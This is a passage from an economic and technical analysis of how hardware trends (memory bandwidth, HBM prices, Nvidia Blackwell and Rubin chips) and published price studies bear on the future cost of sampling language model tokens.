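| Bandwidth 1.9× instead | $28 | $11 |
| The divergence halts because arithmetic slows to 1.6× | $39 | $39 |
| The divergence halts because bandwidth speeds up to 3× | $11 | $11 |
| First row, but each GB/s of HBM costs the same as today | $45–62 | $13–18 |
| First row, but each GB/s of HBM costs 1.35× more every two years | $53–93 | $15–27 |
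| The step from Blackwell to Rubin, repeated once, in 4 bits | $65 | $31 |

Assuming a constant hourly cost is optimistic for a chip with growing bandwidth, because the price of each GB/s would have to fall 2.56-fold in four years, and it has recently been rising. If HBM prices stay flat, the memory-bound job costs $45 to $62. If they keep rising at the 2023–2025 rate and chip makers pass the increase on with their usual markup, four years of hardware progress make the job only 7% cheaper.

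Among the plausible assumptions, the price of HBM matters most for memory-bound sampling. Raising bandwidth growth from 1.6× to 1.9× saves $11, while the more expensive HBM adds between $14 and $54. If bandwidth grew as fast as arithmetic, the proportional saving would be larger than any other in the table, but that would require something like memory stacked on the processor, which no one sells at this scale yet.

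The compute-to-bandwidth ratio can stop rising because bandwidth growth speeds up or because compute growth slows down. If compute growth slows to match bandwidth, memory-bound sampling costs the same as it would have otherwise, and compute-bound sampling costs $39 instead of $11. Forecasts based on the ratio alone can't distinguish this case from one where bandwidth catches up.

### The record of token prices

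Most studies of past prices find that they fell much faster than the rate in any row of that table. Under the first row's assumptions, hardware alone would make a memory-bound token about 1.3 times cheaper each year and a compute-bound token about 1.7 times cheaper.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied each model's token use on a benchmark by its token prices, so their figures include the cost of newer models' long reasoning. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the lowest price for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science and competition maths. The rate nearly halves if they also count models that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the bottom band.

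Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated a much slower decline from January 2025 to July 2026, about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability measure, then regressed list prices on it to find how the price of a given capability changed from month to month. The estimate ranges from 1.4- to 2.4-fold a year depending on how the calculation treats errors in the capability measure.

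| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cost of completing tasks | since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5–10× |
| Zhu | List prices of all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

The studies measure different things. A buyer who always moves to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall at roughly the first two rates, while the average price on the market fell more slowly. Zhu's index moves in steps when new models arrive. Half of its total change came in February and September 2025, and it didn't fall from January to July 2026. The halt coincides with the surge in memory prices, but list prices also depend on competition and on how scarce chips are, so the timing is weak evidence that memory prices caused it. Zhu also could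 not establish that the price per completed task had fallen, though the data covered few of the cheapest models.

Long-run price drops also combine the effects of several causes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year, and the newer model is also far better. The trend broke around May 2024, and the prices of expensive and cheap models have followed different trends since.

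Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They used only open-weight models, which anyone can run, so prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attribute about a threefold fall per year to better models and software. They take the hardware part from a published trend in AI GPUs. If that trend measures arithmetic per dollar, it overstates the hardware gains for memory-bound sampling, and the contribution from models and software is a little higher than threefold.

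A threefold gain each year compounds to 81-fold over four years, compared with 2.56-fold from bandwidth. Nineteen months of data is too little to justify extending that rate for four years, but the earlier sections do contain examples of gains of about threefold. Replacing grouped-query with latent attention made the worked example 3.6 times as fast on an unchanged H100, a larger gain than four years of bandwidth growth in the first row.

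### Serving benchmarks across generations

Benchmarks that run the same model on successive chips come closer to isolating the effect of the hardware. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with Blackwell on DeepSeek R1, using prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The Rubin figures came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that tested a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

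At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, a token cost about 1.5 times as much on Blackwell as on Rubin. The cost model predicts a ratio between 1.24, if bandwidth is the limit, and 1.80, if 4-bit arithmetic is. With Blackwell's 2025 software, the ratio was a little over 2. So about a year of software work cut the cost per token on Blackwell by a factor of roughly 1.4, almost as much as switching to Rubin did.

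At 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin had a threefold advantage over current Blackwell and a fivefold advantage over the 2025 version. Nvidia and CoreWeave highlighted a tenfold gain per megawatt over the 2025 version at 150 tokens per second.

The largest figure comes from Nvidia itself. In *More Performance From Every Byte*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Elmeleegy (2026) writes that throughput per dollar on agent work rose by up to 30 times from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, while HBM capacity rose only 3%. Nvidia's technical account gives the gain as 30 times the throughput per megawatt, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. Nvidia made this measurement, and SemiAnalysis has yet to review it. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* also reports a 35-fold lower cost per token.

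The test itself is independent. It replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the original pauses for tool use (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The median request in the DeepSeek-V4 runs had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. But SemiAnalysis had no Rubin results when it launched the benchmark in August, so its page doesn't confirm the 30-fold gain.

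By SemiAnalysis' cost estimates, 30 times the throughput per dollar would need about 45 times the throughput per GPU. Rubin has 2.4 times Blackwell Ultra's bandwidth and 2.3 times its 4-bit arithmetic. The gap between 2.4 and 45 looks like proof that software did nearly everything, but a speed target can also magnify a hardware gain. When every user must get a token within a fixed time, the chip first spends part of that time reading the weights, and only the remainder is available for reading caches. If reading the weights takes a share w of the time on the old chip, then 2.4 times the bandwidth raises the number of sequences by

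(2.4 − w) ÷ (1 − w)

The gain is 3.8-fold at w = 0.5, 15-fold at 0.9, and 29-fold at 0.95. Near the old chip's top speed, almost any ratio is possible. Ibarra and colleagues make the same point about their 5.4-fold figure at 300 tokens per second, a speed Blackwell Ultra could barely reach. A bulk job has no such deadline, so it gains only 2.4-fold from the hardware, or about 1.6-fold per dollar.

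Other results show how little a single ratio says about the chips:

- Nvidia reports that Blackwell Ultra beats the older H200 per megawatt by up to 15 times on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3.
- Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia's chips more than 20 times as fast as AMD's MI355X on Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user. Both sides ran SGLang, and the MI355X has as much memory bandwidth as Blackwell.
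- SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program that fuses the whole decode step into one GPU operation. On a single server of Blackwell chips, it gave each user tokens about three times as fast as a rack of Blackwell Ultra running ordinary software.
- In November, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported a gain of more than 10 times per watt on agent work in MLPerf, an industry-wide benchmark. The same round showed Rubin up to twice as fast at training, a job without per-user speed targets.

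Comparing Blackwell with Blackwell Ultra is more useful for a bulk sampler, because the two chips have the same bandwidth. Ultra has 50% more memory, and since the weights take up the same space on both, an eight-GPU Ultra server had room for 43 million tokens of cache instead of 22 million. The Ultra server handled 384 sessions at once and had 91% of the input it needed in HBM, while the Blackwell server handled 196 and had 73%. The two performed about the same per dollar, though Ultra had a somewhat higher maximum throughput.

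A lower price can outweigh weaker specifications. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that Google's Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra when running Qwen3.5 in 8 bits. Ironwood has 8% less bandwidth and 8-bit compute than either, so most of its advantage must come from a lower cost per hour.

### How far the trend can be extended

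Arithmetic throughput grew faster than memory bandwidth over both of the four-year periods above and in every published estimate of the long-run trend. The bandwidth of one HBM stack has grown about 1.5-fold every two years since 2013. According to SemiAnalysis, memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, has not improved from one GPU generation to the next.

The price trends have been much less reliable. The price of ordinary DRAM fell for years and then quadrupled within a single year. Growth in the compute-to-bandwidth ratio also depended on changes that chip makers can't keep repeating, such as moving to matrix units and halving the width of number formats. Nvidia even cut Rubin's bandwidth by 13% when the chip was already in production.

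The fits behind the growth rates are weak because they cover few generations. Epoch AI's 2023 estimates, based on 47 chips, have FLOP/s doubling every 2.1 to 2.6 years and bandwidth every 3 to 5. Combining opposite ends of those ranges, the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth could double in under four years or take almost twenty. Those are extreme cases, since both estimates would have to be off in opposite directions. But the 47 chips are also far from independent, because many come from the same few companies and chips of one generation share the same memory technology. The number of separate observations is therefore closer to the number of generations.

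A four-year forecast covers about two hardware generations, so it involves guessing two sets of design decisions. Nvidia's next architecture, Feynman, will stack silicon in three dimensions, according to Ibarra and colleagues, which could raise bandwidth or arithmetic throughput depending on what Nvidia stacks. A forecast for the next generation can use announced memory speeds and contract prices. Beyond that, a range such as $28 to $93 for the memory-bound job is about as precise as the evidence allows, and at ten years a fitted growth rate is very weak evidence.

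Another reason to doubt the scenarios is that they keep the model fixed, while designers adapt models to the hardware. Nobody will choose a cache-heavy model in 2030 if reading caches is what makes sampling expensive. Suppose designers can always halve the bytes a model reads by doubling its arithmetic. If a model fully uses the hardware's arithmetic and bandwidth, and these grow 9× and 2.56×, designers would change it to do 1.9 times the FLOPs on about half the bytes. It would then run 4.8 times as fast, the geometric mean of the two growth rates. Designers have sometimes done better than this trade-off, as with grouped-query attention, which cut the cache without adding arithmetic.

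Chip designers are also adapting to limited memory bandwidth. Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of 8-bit values shared by 512 weights, so each weight takes 3.125 bits instead of the 4.25 bits of a common 4-bit format. When reading weights is the bottleneck, this has the same effect as 36% more bandwidth. The effect on accuracy will depend on how well software chooses the values in the table.

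Cheaper tokens also change how many tokens people use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, even though the cost of matching any past score fell. A forecast of what a laboratory will spend on sampling therefore needs separate estimates of how many samples it will draw and how long they will be, neither of which can be derived from the growth rates of chips.
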